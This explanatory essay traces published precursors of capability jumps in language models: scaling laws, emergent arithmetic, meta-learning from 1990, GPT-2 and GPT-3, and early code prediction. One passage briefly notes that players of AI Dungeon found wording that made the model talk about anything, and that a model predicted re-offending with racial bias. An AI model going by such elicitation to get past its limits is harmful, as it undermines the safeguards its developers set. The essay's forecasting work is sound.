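# Published precursors of surprising jumps in language model abilities

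## What counts as a precursor, and what counts as a surprise

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Since 2020, language models have repeatedly shown abilities that most observers did not expect. They learned new tasks from a few examples, wrote computer programs, reasoned in written steps, operated tools such as calculators and search engines and, in 2026, solved open problems in mathematics. In most of these cases, somebody had already published a precursor, meaning a result or an argument that pointed to the ability, sometimes years ahead. Recognising precursors in time can help people put safeguards in place before a model acquires a dangerous ability.

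### How language models learn, and how researchers score them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it receives a stretch of human-written text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An optimisation procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the network that determine its output. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 175 billion of them.

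*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) uses indirect learning to explain how models trained only to predict text gain abilities beyond fluent writing, which is not an obvious result of such narrow training. Predicting well what a character in a story will say next depends on what that character wants and knows, so training on prediction also builds some capacity to infer such things. Nolfi notes that the range of skills acquired this way surprised even the developers.

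People use a trained model by giving it a prompt, which is text that the model continues. A prompt may contain only an instruction, or it may also include solved examples of the task. Brown and colleagues typically supplied between 10 and 100 examples and called this few-shot. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on a smaller collection of examples, usually thousands or more for a given task. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with an agreed scoring method, which lets researchers compare models.

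Training has its own score, the loss, which measures how well the model predicts a test text. Each token contributes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the loss is the average of these contributions. A token given a probability of one half contributes 0.69, one given a probability of one tenth contributes 2.3, and one predicted with certainty contributes zero, so a lower loss is better.

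Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss falls along a remarkably regular curve. For a model with N parameters and enough training data, it is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a fitted constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. This is a scaling law, and because N appears under a fixed exponent it is a power law, which makes a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. The exponent is small. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the quantity of training data and for computing power.

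Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the line cannot stay straight forever, because the loss must level off before it reaches zero. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives a later formula that includes this limit: L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Both formulas describe experiments within some range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating such a law as a universal theorem, because the slope can differ between experimental regimes.

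### Predictable averages, unpredictable abilities

A developer who knows the scaling law can predict roughly what loss a model ten times larger will reach. The main point of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), written at the AI company Anthropic, is that this average performance is predictable but individual abilities often are not.

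Their clearest case is arithmetic. Brown and colleagues had trained GPT-3 in eight sizes and given each model the same 2,000 three-digit addition problems, with solved examples in the prompt. Every model below 6 billion parameters got under 1% right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The table lists each model's score beside the loss that Kaplan's formula gives for its size, scaled so that the smallest model's loss is 100.

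| Parameters | Additions correct, of 2,000 | Share correct | Loss by the formula (smallest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3 | 0.15% | 100 |
| 350 million | 9 | 0.45% | 92 |
| 760 million | 6 | 0.30% | 87 |
| 1.3 billion | 11 | 0.55% | 84 |
| 2.7 billion | 15 | 0.75% | 79 |
| 6.7 billion | 18 | 0.90% | 74 |
| 13 billion | 168 | 8.4% | 70 |
| 175 billion | 1,608 | 80.4% | 58 |

A reader could not foresee the jump in correct sums in the bottom two rows from the losses in the right-hand column. Between the last two models, the loss drops by less than a fifth while the number of correct sums rises almost tenfold. Kaplan's experiments stopped at 1.5 billion parameters, so the lower half of the right-hand column is extrapolated.

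Ganguli and colleagues gave two more examples. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark where guessing scores 25%. The full model, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60%. In a family of Google models that wrote short programs, the share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase. The programming example is the weakest of the three because its seven-point rise is much smaller than the jump in arithmetic.

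They explain this by analogy with weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than any one day. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and three-digit sums make up a tiny part of it, so performance on the sums can change completely while barely changing the average.

Task scores are still hard to predict from loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed published attempts to do so and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off, and a few get worse. But according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), two models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, even when nobody could have named those abilities in advance. A developer can therefore use loss to tell that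 a model has advanced, but not to tell which abilities it has gained.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

Part of the suddenness is arithmetic. If a model must get all k steps of a task right, and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^k. With five steps, it succeeds 59% of the time when p = 0.9 and 95% of the time when p = 0.99.

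The effect is stronger when accuracy per step is lower. If accuracy per step rises evenly from 30% to 50% to 70% to 90%, success on the five-step task rises from 0.2% to 3% to 17% to 59%. Someone who looks only at finished tasks sees almost no progress during the first half of that rise, then a sharp increase.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, connected this calculation to the scaling law. If loss falls smoothly with model size, the probability of a correct token rises smoothly too, and the probability of getting L tokens in a row correct is that probability raised to the power L. They treat the formula as an approximation because tokens are not independent.

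Applying the same calculation in reverse to GPT-3's addition scores, with three digits to get right, gives an accuracy per digit of about 21% at 6.7 billion parameters, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. These figures are rough, since many of the answers have four digits and GPT-3 does not necessarily produce them one digit at a time. Accuracy per digit climbs much more gently than the scores in the table. It still rises steeply between the last two models, but they differ thirteenfold in size, with no model in between.

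The probabilities a model gives to possible answers sometimes show progress before the model answers correctly. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) looked at these probabilities in GPT-3 models of different sizes for the question "What is 6 times 4?" The smallest models favoured small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger ones shifted probability towards multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest strongly favoured 24. A pass-or-fail test would have marked the first two groups wrong, although the second had made some progress towards multiplication.

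Small gains in accuracy matter even more on long tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the formula to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to one half. The answer is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. This gives about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a benchmark of short questions, yet it makes the feasible task ten times longer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that if the error per step keeps shrinking by a constant proportion each year, the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially.

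Long tasks are harder for real models than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then had them look up one word after another and keep a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but among those that answered without intermediate reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. This was partly because a model that has made one mistake is more likely to make another.

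### Three ways for an ability to surprise

A capability jump is an improvement that exceeds what informed observers expected for that date. Because this definition depends partly on expectations, the same result may be a jump to the public but not to a specialist. The definition also doesn't specify how the ability came about, which can happen in three quite different ways.

**An ability appears in a larger model.** The three-digit sums are an example. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) named such abilities "emergent" and defined them as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict them. Researchers have disputed ever since whether the models themselves change abruptly or all-or-nothing scoring makes the change look abrupt.

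**Somebody finds an ability in a model that already exists.** A language model accepts any text as input, and nobody can try every input before release. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on a fine-tuned GPT-3. Players discovered that the right wording could get it to talk about anything. Ganguli and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict if criminal defendants would re-offend, a use they considered plainly wrong for a language model. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program designed for the task. Its racial bias was similar to that of COMPAS, and worse when the prompt mentioned race. The model had this ability before anyone thought to look for it. Finding the prompt, tools or further training that bring out such an ability is called elicitation.

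**A new training method produces the ability.** On Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single reply when it answered directly. R1, the version of it that its developer trained to write out a long chain of reasoning first, completed more than 100. A chart of loss against model size would not have shown that difference. Nolfi had left open the possibility of something similar in 2023. He expected models trained only to predict human text to stay within the range of human abilities, but he made no such claim for systems that learn by trial and error, such as AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself.

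The line between finding an ability that a model already has and producing a new one is blurred. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies reporting that training after the initial next-token stage often draws out latent abilities, so models that used similar amounts of computing power can differ widely in what they do. How an ability arises still matters for forecasting, because scores from smaller models may give warning of abilities that come with size, but they give little warning of those that come from a clever prompt and even less of those that come from a training method nobody has yet applied to language models.

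### Precursors, lead time and closeness

A precursor is a dated public result, demonstration or argument that showed or predicted an ability before people widely recognised it. The lead time is the interval between the precursor's date and that wide recognition.

A precursor's date matters, and so does whether it was public. Brown and colleagues published the 13-billion-parameter model's 8% score in the same May 2020 paper as the 80% score it appears to foreshadow, so outsiders got no advance notice. Only people inside OpenAI could have had any.

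The date when a jump was recognized is harder to fix than the date of its precursor. Ganguli and colleagues counted announcements of language models as large as GPT-3 and found a burst about a year after GPT-3. Its recognition could therefore be dated to 2020, when its paper appeared, or to 2021, when rival developers announced models as large. Lead times are best treated as accurate to within about a year.

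Precursors also differ in how close they come to the later ability:

- **The same idea in another kind of system.** Smooth scaling is itself an example. Ganguli and colleagues trace the first observation of it to work on machine translation and speech recognition, and Henighan and colleagues date the earliest studies to 2017, three years before Kaplan's formula for language models. A precursor like this shows that an idea can work somewhere. Whether it will carry over is a guess.
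- **The same behaviour at a weak level.** Here the system is already a language model and does the task badly. A weak score gives forecasters something to extrapolate, provided the test is large enough to register it: on a test of 100 additions instead of 2,000, the smallest GPT-3 model would most likely have scored zero. Many weak results also lead nowhere.
- **The same result, unnoticed.** Someone reports the ability at close to its later strength and few people take it up. There is nothing left to forecast in such a case, and the failure is one of attention.

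Once an ability has appeared, someone searching the earlier literature can almost always find a paper that describes something similar. The harder test is whether a reader at the time had reason to pick that paper out from all the others that looked just as promising.

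## Learning from examples in the prompt, 1990 to 2020

In-context learning means doing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. It became widely known in May 2020, with GPT-3. For thirty years before that, researchers had published work on neural networks that learn with fixed weights, mostly on small problems in logic, images and games. A second line of research, from 2017 on, found that models trained only to predict text also learned other skills. GPT-2 combined the two lines of research in 2019.

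### Learning with fixed weights

A neural network normally learns by changing its weights. In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that a network can also learn while its weights stay fixed. Their theorem is about recurrent networks, which feed some of their signals back into themselves at the next step. A recurrent network with fixed weights can approximate a network whose weights change under a learning algorithm. The theorem covers most of the networks and algorithms of the time.

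Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, illustrate the construction with a single connection. An ordinary connection multiplies its input x by a weight w. A learning rule computes the new weight from the input, the output y, the error δ and the old weight:

w_new = f(x, y, δ, w_old)

The rule f is a function, so a second small network with fixed weights can compute it. If that network feeds its result back to itself, the loop holds w as a circulating signal. A unit that multiplies x by this signal then replaces the original connection. The new system adapts to examples just as the old one did, but it does so by changing the signal, while the fixed weights hold the learning rule.

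Cotter and Conwell (1991), in *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics*, suggested that to understand a living nervous system, researchers might have to find fixed parameters spread throughout the network. Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, gave a method for designing networks that could learn any function from a possibly very large set, and compared the signal loops in these networks to short-term memory.

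### Training a network to learn, 2001

These networks could learn because their designers had built a learning rule into them. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell showed in *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001) that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, could find such a rule by itself. Their companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, sets out the method. It starts from the premise that any recurrent network is already a kind of learner. A network with random weights is "simply a very inefficient learning machine", and gradient descent can turn it into a better one. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

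The novelty lay in how they arranged the training data:

1. They chose a family of tasks. The simplest family was the sixteen functions that take two true-or-false inputs and return one true-or-false output, such as AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one input is true).
2. They picked one function at random and ran 256 random pairs of inputs through the network. At each step the network received the current two inputs and the correct answer to the previous step, and it had to output the answer to the current one.
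3. They switched to another randomly chosen function, without marking the change in the input. A hundred such stretches made up one pass through the data.
4. They adjusted the weights by gradient descent to reduce the error over all the functions together, for 800 passes.
5. They then tested the network on fresh sequences, with its weights frozen.

The function keeps changing, so weights that compute only one function do badly on the others. The error falls only if the network uses recent examples to identify the current function. After training, the network needed about ten steps to do this, even for XOR. This is close to the best possible, because identifying the function with certainty requires seeing all four possible input pairs, and random draws take a little over eight steps on average to produce them all.

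When Younger and colleagues examined the network's memory cells, they found that it had numbered the sixteen functions in binary, using four cells. This works only for a short list. Their hardest family had no list at all:

y = a·x₁² + b·x₂² + c·x₁x₂ + d·x₁ + e·x₂ + f

Each of the six coefficients could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the test functions were almost certainly new to the network. After 25,000 training passes, the network could learn a new function from 30 to 35 examples. Of the several network designs tested, only the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has gates that control what enters and leaves its memory, fully succeeded.

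This was in-context learning by the definition above, 19 years before GPT-3. The prompt was a sequence of numbers, and the tasks all came from one narrow family.

### Handwritten characters and slot machines, 2016

*One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues, 2016), from Google DeepMind, applied the method to images. It used Omniglot, a collection of over 1,600 handwritten characters with only a few drawings of each. In every training episode the network saw 50 drawings of five characters and received the correct label for each drawing one step late. The labels changed from episode to episode, so a character labelled 3 in one might be 5 in the next. The weights therefore could not store which label went with which character, and the network had to learn this during the episode.

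After 100,000 episodes, the researchers stopped training and tested the network on characters it had never seen. They gave the same task to people, who could not look back at earlier drawings or take notes. The table shows the percentage of correct labels by how many times a character had appeared in the episode. Random guessing would give 20% correct labels.

| | 1st appearance | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
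|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with external memory | 36.4 | 82.8 | 94.9 | 98.1 |
| People | 34.5 | 57.3 | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| LSTM | 24.4 | 49.5 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Feedforward network | 24.4 | 19.6 | 22.8 | 19.5 |

The best network scored above 20% in the first column because, when a drawing matched nothing in its memory, it tended to guess a label not already in use. The feedforward network, which has no memory from one step to the next, never improved.

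Santoro and colleagues added the external memory because they thought the memory inside ordinary recurrent networks was unlikely to cope with tasks involving a lot of new information. The LSTM's scores supported this view at that scale. So even meta-learning researchers did not expect a general-purpose network to be enough.

Two other papers from the same year replaced correct answers with rewards. Both used the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player must find a good slot machine among several with unknown odds without wasting too many pulls. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained an LSTM on 20,000 two-machine problems, with its previous choice and the resulting reward among its inputs. With its weights frozen, the network did better on new problems than two standard algorithms, but not as well as the Gittins index, which gives the optimal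 strategy. When they removed the reward from its inputs, it did no better than chance, so its learning within each problem depended on the inputs it received during play.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) tested a network on choosing among up to 50 slot machines. With ten machines and 100 pulls, the network won 83.5 times on average, against 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins strategy and 49.9 for random play. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it fell behind the Gittins approximation, winning 439 times to 464. It caught up when they trained it to copy the Gittins strategy's choices, which showed that the network could run a better learning algorithm than its original training had found. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, a co-author, later co-wrote the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers.

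Little of this work dealt with language, though *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) included a one-shot task built from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. In all these experiments, the researchers built the family of tasks themselves, and the networks learned new tasks from that family.

### Skills from predicting text, 2017 and 2018

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network at OpenAI to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, of 82 million Amazon product reviews. Although the training included no labels, one of the network's 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favourable. A single threshold fitted to that unit classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9%. When they held the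 unit at its positive or negative value, the model wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

This "sentiment neuron" showed that a network trained to predict the next character could learn a concept it had not been explicitly trained to recognize. It was also narrow. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the network scored slightly below a simple method based on counting short phrases, and ten thousand times as many labelled examples improved its accuracy by little more than one percentage point. "Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" suggests that one cause was that the model had read only product reviews, which rarely mention things like a restaurant's atmosphere. Using the neuron also required finding it and fitting a classifier to it.

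*A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) used a language model, without a classifier, to answer the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 questions about pronouns meant to require common sense. One question asks what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate and used the model to compute the probability of the rest of the sentence. If "is too big" is more probable after "the trophy" than after "the suitcase", the method chooses the trophy.

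A group of 14 models combined in this way answered 63.7% of the 273 questions correctly, a score far too high to be luck. The previous best system, which used hand-built knowledge bases and training on labelled questions, had scored 52.8%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had trained four of the 14 models on web pages chosen for their similarity to the test questions, though without the answers. The other ten models reached 61.5%, so most of the gain remains without those pages.

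In the same month, *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018), from the software company Salesforce, put ten tasks into one format. Each example had a context, a question and an answer, and the question named the task, as in "What is the translation from English to German?" A single network learned all ten tasks from labelled examples. Its scores added up to 572 out of a possible 1,000, close to the 586 reached by ten separately trained copies of the network. Compared with those copies, it scored lower on translation (13.7 points, down from 25.5) but higher on extracting facts about relations never seen in training (34.7, up from 15.6).

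McCann and colleagues also reported that the network could do some text classification it had not been trained to do. The lecturer in Stanford's *In-context Learning, Pt 1* (2023) calls theirs the earliest paper he knows of on using plain-language instructions to switch one model between tasks. The network still needed a labelled dataset for each of its ten training tasks.

### GPT-2, February 2019

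*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GPT-2, treated the Decathlon's limitation as a meta-learning problem, in which each dataset and its goal count as one training example. Machine learning systems usually need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, but the two most ambitious multitask projects, one of them the Decathlon, had 10 and 17 datasets. Building thousands by hand was hardly practical.

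"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" (2019) looked for tasks in existing text. Web pages contain questions followed by answers, and articles followed by summaries. Its training data included a quotation from a speaker who disliked the English word "perfume" and preferred the French "parfum", which amounts to one example of translation. When a text contains a task, an input and the right answer, predicting the text includes predicting the answer, so a model that predicted such text perfectly would also do the task perfectly.

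This argument does not establish how large a model or how much text it takes to get close. In preliminary experiments on artificial data, sufficiently large language models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct training. Radford and colleagues speculated that the same would happen with ordinary web text, and built GPT-2 to test this. They collected about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted for, and trained four models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the largest of which was GPT-2.

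The models were transformers, a type of network that processes all the preceding text at once instead of carrying a summary forward from step to step. To make GPT-2 do a task, the researchers gave it text that the task's result would naturally follow. The F1, ROUGE and BLEU scores in the table measure overlap with human-written answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Prompt | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
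|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | The passage, the conversation so far, and a marker that opens an answer | 55 F1 | 89 for people |
| Summaries of news articles | The article, then "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read" | 21.4 ROUGE | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article, 31.6 for its first three |
| Translation | Pairs of the form "English sentence = French sentence", then a new sentence and an equals sign | 5 BLEU into French, 11.5 into English | 33.5 into English for the best system that learned without translated pairs |
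| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | Several questions with short answers, then a new question | 4.1% correct | 30 to 50% for systems that search for the answer |

The strongest result was on CoQA, where the model equalled or beat three of the four baseline systems, all of which had trained on the test's 127,000 questions and answers. Some of this performance came from shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage.

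The other scores are poor, but they show that the prompt worked. Removing "TL;DR:" lowered the summary score from 21.4 to 15.0. The translation result surprised the researchers because they had tried to remove all non-English pages from the training data. A later check found only 10 megabytes of French, about 500 times less than earlier work had used to learn translation without translated pairs.

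Scores also rose with model size. Radford and colleagues described the trend as log-linear, meaning that multiplying a model's size by a given factor adds a similar number of points each time. On factual questions, the smallest model got under 1% right, and GPT-2 got more than five times as many right. On some tests, the gains shrank with each increase in size. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage that people can complete only after reading all of it, the four models scored 46%, 55%, 60% and 63%, from smallest to largest.

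GPT-2 thus showed the same behaviour weakly, with a trend that could be extrapolated. Its developers still called its performance on tasks it had not been trained for "far from use-able", and they planned to fine-tune the model next. Specialists could find the method hard to believe. The lecturer in the Stanford course remembers assuming that OpenAI must have trained the model to treat "TL;DR:" as a command for summaries.

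### GPT-3, May 2020

Brown and colleagues began their GPT-3 paper by noting how weak those results were. GPT-2's score of 55 on CoQA was by then more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned system, and they wrote that the approach needed substantial improvement before it could be practical. They tried a larger model because loss falls smoothly with scale, and lower loss tends to go with better performance on tasks. In-context learning requires a model to absorb many skills into its parameters, so they considered it "plausible" that this ability would also grow strongly with scale.

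This hypothesis appeared in the same paper as the results, so it is weaker evidence of foresight than a forecast published before them would be. But OpenAI paid to train a model with ten times as many parameters as any previous one of its type, which suggests that people there took the hypothesis seriously before training it.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also tested GPT-3 in zero-shot and one-shot settings. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contains only an instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. In the one-shot setting, it also contains one solved example. The results below are percentages of correct answers, except for CoQA, which uses F1. TriviaQA, WebQuestions and Natural Questions are sets of factual questions, which GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up.

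| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 one-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 55 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | over 90 |
| TriviaQA | – | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions | – | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions | 4.1 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| LAMBADA | 63.2 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |

The TriviaQA result stands out because GPT-3 beat a system that had been fine-tuned on the task and could search 21 million documents. On CoQA, GPT-3 made nearly all of its improvement over GPT-2 without examples, and adding them raised the score by only 3.5 points. On WebQuestions, examples almost tripled the score. Brown and colleagues suggested that the style of those questions or answers was unusual for GPT-3, and that the examples helped it adapt.

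Across 42 benchmarks, zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size while few-shot scores rose faster, so larger models gained more from the same examples. On LAMBADA, the few-shot prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points but raised the largest model's by 10, so someone who tested only the smallest model would have concluded that examples reduce accuracy.

GPT-3 still did badly on some reading tests and on ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another. A programming error had also left some test material in its training data. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports little effect on most scores and marks or withholds those that the error might have inflated. GPT-3's other results and its jump in three-digit addition turned in-context learning from a curiosity into a practical method. The Stanford lecture dates the idea to GPT-2 and its "cultural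 moment" to GPT-3.

### Who expected scale to be enough

Before GPT-3, several people argued that larger models would be much better, though most did not mention in-context learning among the expected improvements. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) that error in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition falls as a power law in the amount of training data. Radford and colleagues cited this work in 2019 and observed that their own, noisier results suggested similar trends for individual tasks in models with over a billion parameters.

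In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that could use more computing power had eventually beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of the subject. His argument supported the strategy behind GPT-3, but he did not forecast what a language model of a given size would be able to do.

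In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues came closer, warning that the smooth improvement in loss described by their scaling law might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. They did not predict which abilities would change. Several of them, including Kaplan, later co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen made the most explicit case that a large enough network, trained on enough varied data, acquires general abilities such as meta-learning. He argued that this happens because such abilities are the easiest remaining way to predict better, and that much larger models would go further. He wrote it in response to GPT-3, so it is a precursor only of later jumps.

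In October 2018, Walid S. replied to Trinh and Le in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, arguing that their paper had three serious flaws and that data-driven methods could not be serious models of the common sense needed to understand language. Four months later, GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the same Winograd questions, seven points above Trinh and Le's result. The objection was a poor guide to future scores, but it was also partly about what counts as understanding, which a higher score does not settle.

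The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar argument in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (January 2020). He gave examples of GPT-2 writing nonsense about simple everyday situations, and concluded that large-scale word prediction had not given it a reliable model of the world. The failures were real, but they did not show how a model a hundred times larger would do.

In *Experience Grounds Language* (April 2020), Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued that language understanding requires perception, action and contact with other people, which text alone cannot supply. As evidence of diminishing returns, they noted that a recent doubling of model size, to 17 billion parameters, had improved the best LAMBADA score by only 1.5 points. Brown and colleagues quoted the paper's conclusion that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward", and responded with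 GPT-3's LAMBADA results.

Those results support Bisk and colleagues more than one might expect. GPT-3 is about ten times as large as the 17-billion-parameter model, which is 3.4 doublings. At their rate of 1.5 points per doubling, the record of 68% should have risen to about 73%. GPT-3 scored 76% zero-shot, so their rate predicted the effect of size alone fairly well.

Both sides of the argument about model size missed the effect of putting examples in the prompt, which raised GPT-3's LAMBADA score to 86%. With examples, even the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat the earlier 17-billion-parameter model. LAMBADA answers are always the final word of a passage, but without examples a language model may continue the sentence instead. Most of GPT-2's mistakes had been sensible continuations of this kind. A few solved examples make the format clear. Part of the apparent plateau therefore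 came from how the models were prompted, which neither side would have discovered by arguing about size.

### Whether meta-learning theory made it unsurprising

Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, write that in-context learning is "not surprising" from the point of view of meta-learning, and object to descriptions of it as a somewhat magical property of large language models. The network of 2001 made a prediction, received the correct answer at the next step, and used it to improve later predictions. A language model does the same whenever it predicts a token and then reads the actual one. Irie and Gershman add that internet text could provide the necessary variety of tasks.

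The forms do match, and the people who built these models knew it. Radford and colleagues used the idea of a distribution over tasks to justify GPT-2, and Brown and colleagues called in-context learning a kind of meta-learning and cited the 2001 paper. The match gave the small group who knew that literature a reason to run the experiment.

Web text gave a much weaker reason to expect success. Each of the 2001 sequences consisted entirely of examples of one function, and Santoro and colleagues shuffled their labels so that the network had to learn within each episode. Web pages are seldom laid out like that. No theorem about fixed weights could establish whether they contain enough tasks, arranged closely enough to the right pattern, because that depends on the data. Five years after GPT-3, Irie and Gershman wrote only that such text "could" supply what is needed.

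GPT-3's ability may also differ from that of the network that learned quadratic functions. That network had to determine six new numbers from its examples. GPT-3 had already been trained on a great deal of French, so the sentence pairs in its prompt may mainly have indicated which familiar task to do. Brown and colleagues left open how far the model learns a task from the prompt and how far it recognises one from training. The 2001 version of meta-learning theory directly supports only learning from the prompt.

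The theory also did not predict when in-context learning would appear in language models, or at what model size. It applied equally to GPT-2, which could barely translate, and to GPT-3. Someone who knew only the theory could have expected the ability at any time after 2001, or never. The GPT-2 paper, published 15 months before GPT-3, gave more usable warning because it reported scores for four model sizes, and the scores rose with size. But it did not chart how much examples helped models of different sizes. That comparison, in which GPT-3's advantage was greatest, first appeared in the GPT-3 paper.

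## Writing programs, 2012 to 2021

Code synthesis means writing a working program from a description in ordinary language. It became widely known in the summer of 2021, when OpenAI published its Codex model and a version of it powered Copilot, a programming assistant from the code-sharing site GitHub. In 2012, software researchers had shown that code is easier to predict than English, and by 2019 programmers were using a completion tool built on GPT-2. Most of the evidence published before 2021 concerned how closely a model's output resembled human code, and few people had checked whether the model's code worked.

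### Code is more predictable than English

In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) argued that people mostly write simple, repetitive programs, even though programming languages allow great complexity. For example, someone who has typed `for(i=0;i<10` will usually type `;i++){` next. If most code is like this, the statistical models that had already succeeded in speech recognition and translation should work on it too.

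They tested the idea with n-gram models, which predict a token by counting what followed the same few tokens in a training text. For a model that looks back three tokens, the basic estimate is

p(a₄ | a₁a₂a₃) = count(a₁a₂a₃a₄) / count(a₁a₂a₃ followed by anything)

Hindle and colleagues trained such models on ten Java projects and two standard collections of English, then tested each on held-out text. They measured cross-entropy, which is the loss described earlier, expressed in bits. English levelled off at just under 8 bits per token, while Java came to between 3 and 4 bits, and under 2 in some cases. A cross-entropy of 8 bits is equivalent to choosing among 256 equally likely tokens, and 3 to 4 bits to choosing among 8 to 16.

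Much of the regularity in the Java code came from programmers' habits and vocabulary, not just from the language's rigid grammar, which forces them to repeat certain symbols. The researchers trained a model on each of the ten projects and tested it on the other nine. Every model predicted its own project better than the others. If grammar were the only cause, each model should have predicted the other projects as well as its own.

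They then added an n-gram model to Eclipse, a popular program for editing Java, and had it guess every token in 200 held-back files. For tokens of up to six characters, the combined system made 33% to 67% more correct suggestions than Eclipse alone. For longer tokens, the gain was 3% to 16%. About half of the model's correct suggestions were names specific to the project.

Two ideas in the paper look prescient now. Hindle and colleagues remarked that a truly superb model might let programmers do most of their work by pressing the tab key, though they expected to settle for much less. They also proposed treating English and code as two languages and translating between them, learning from the comments that programmers write beside their code. They had in mind summarising and finding existing code, whereas Codex later learned to write new code from much the same material.

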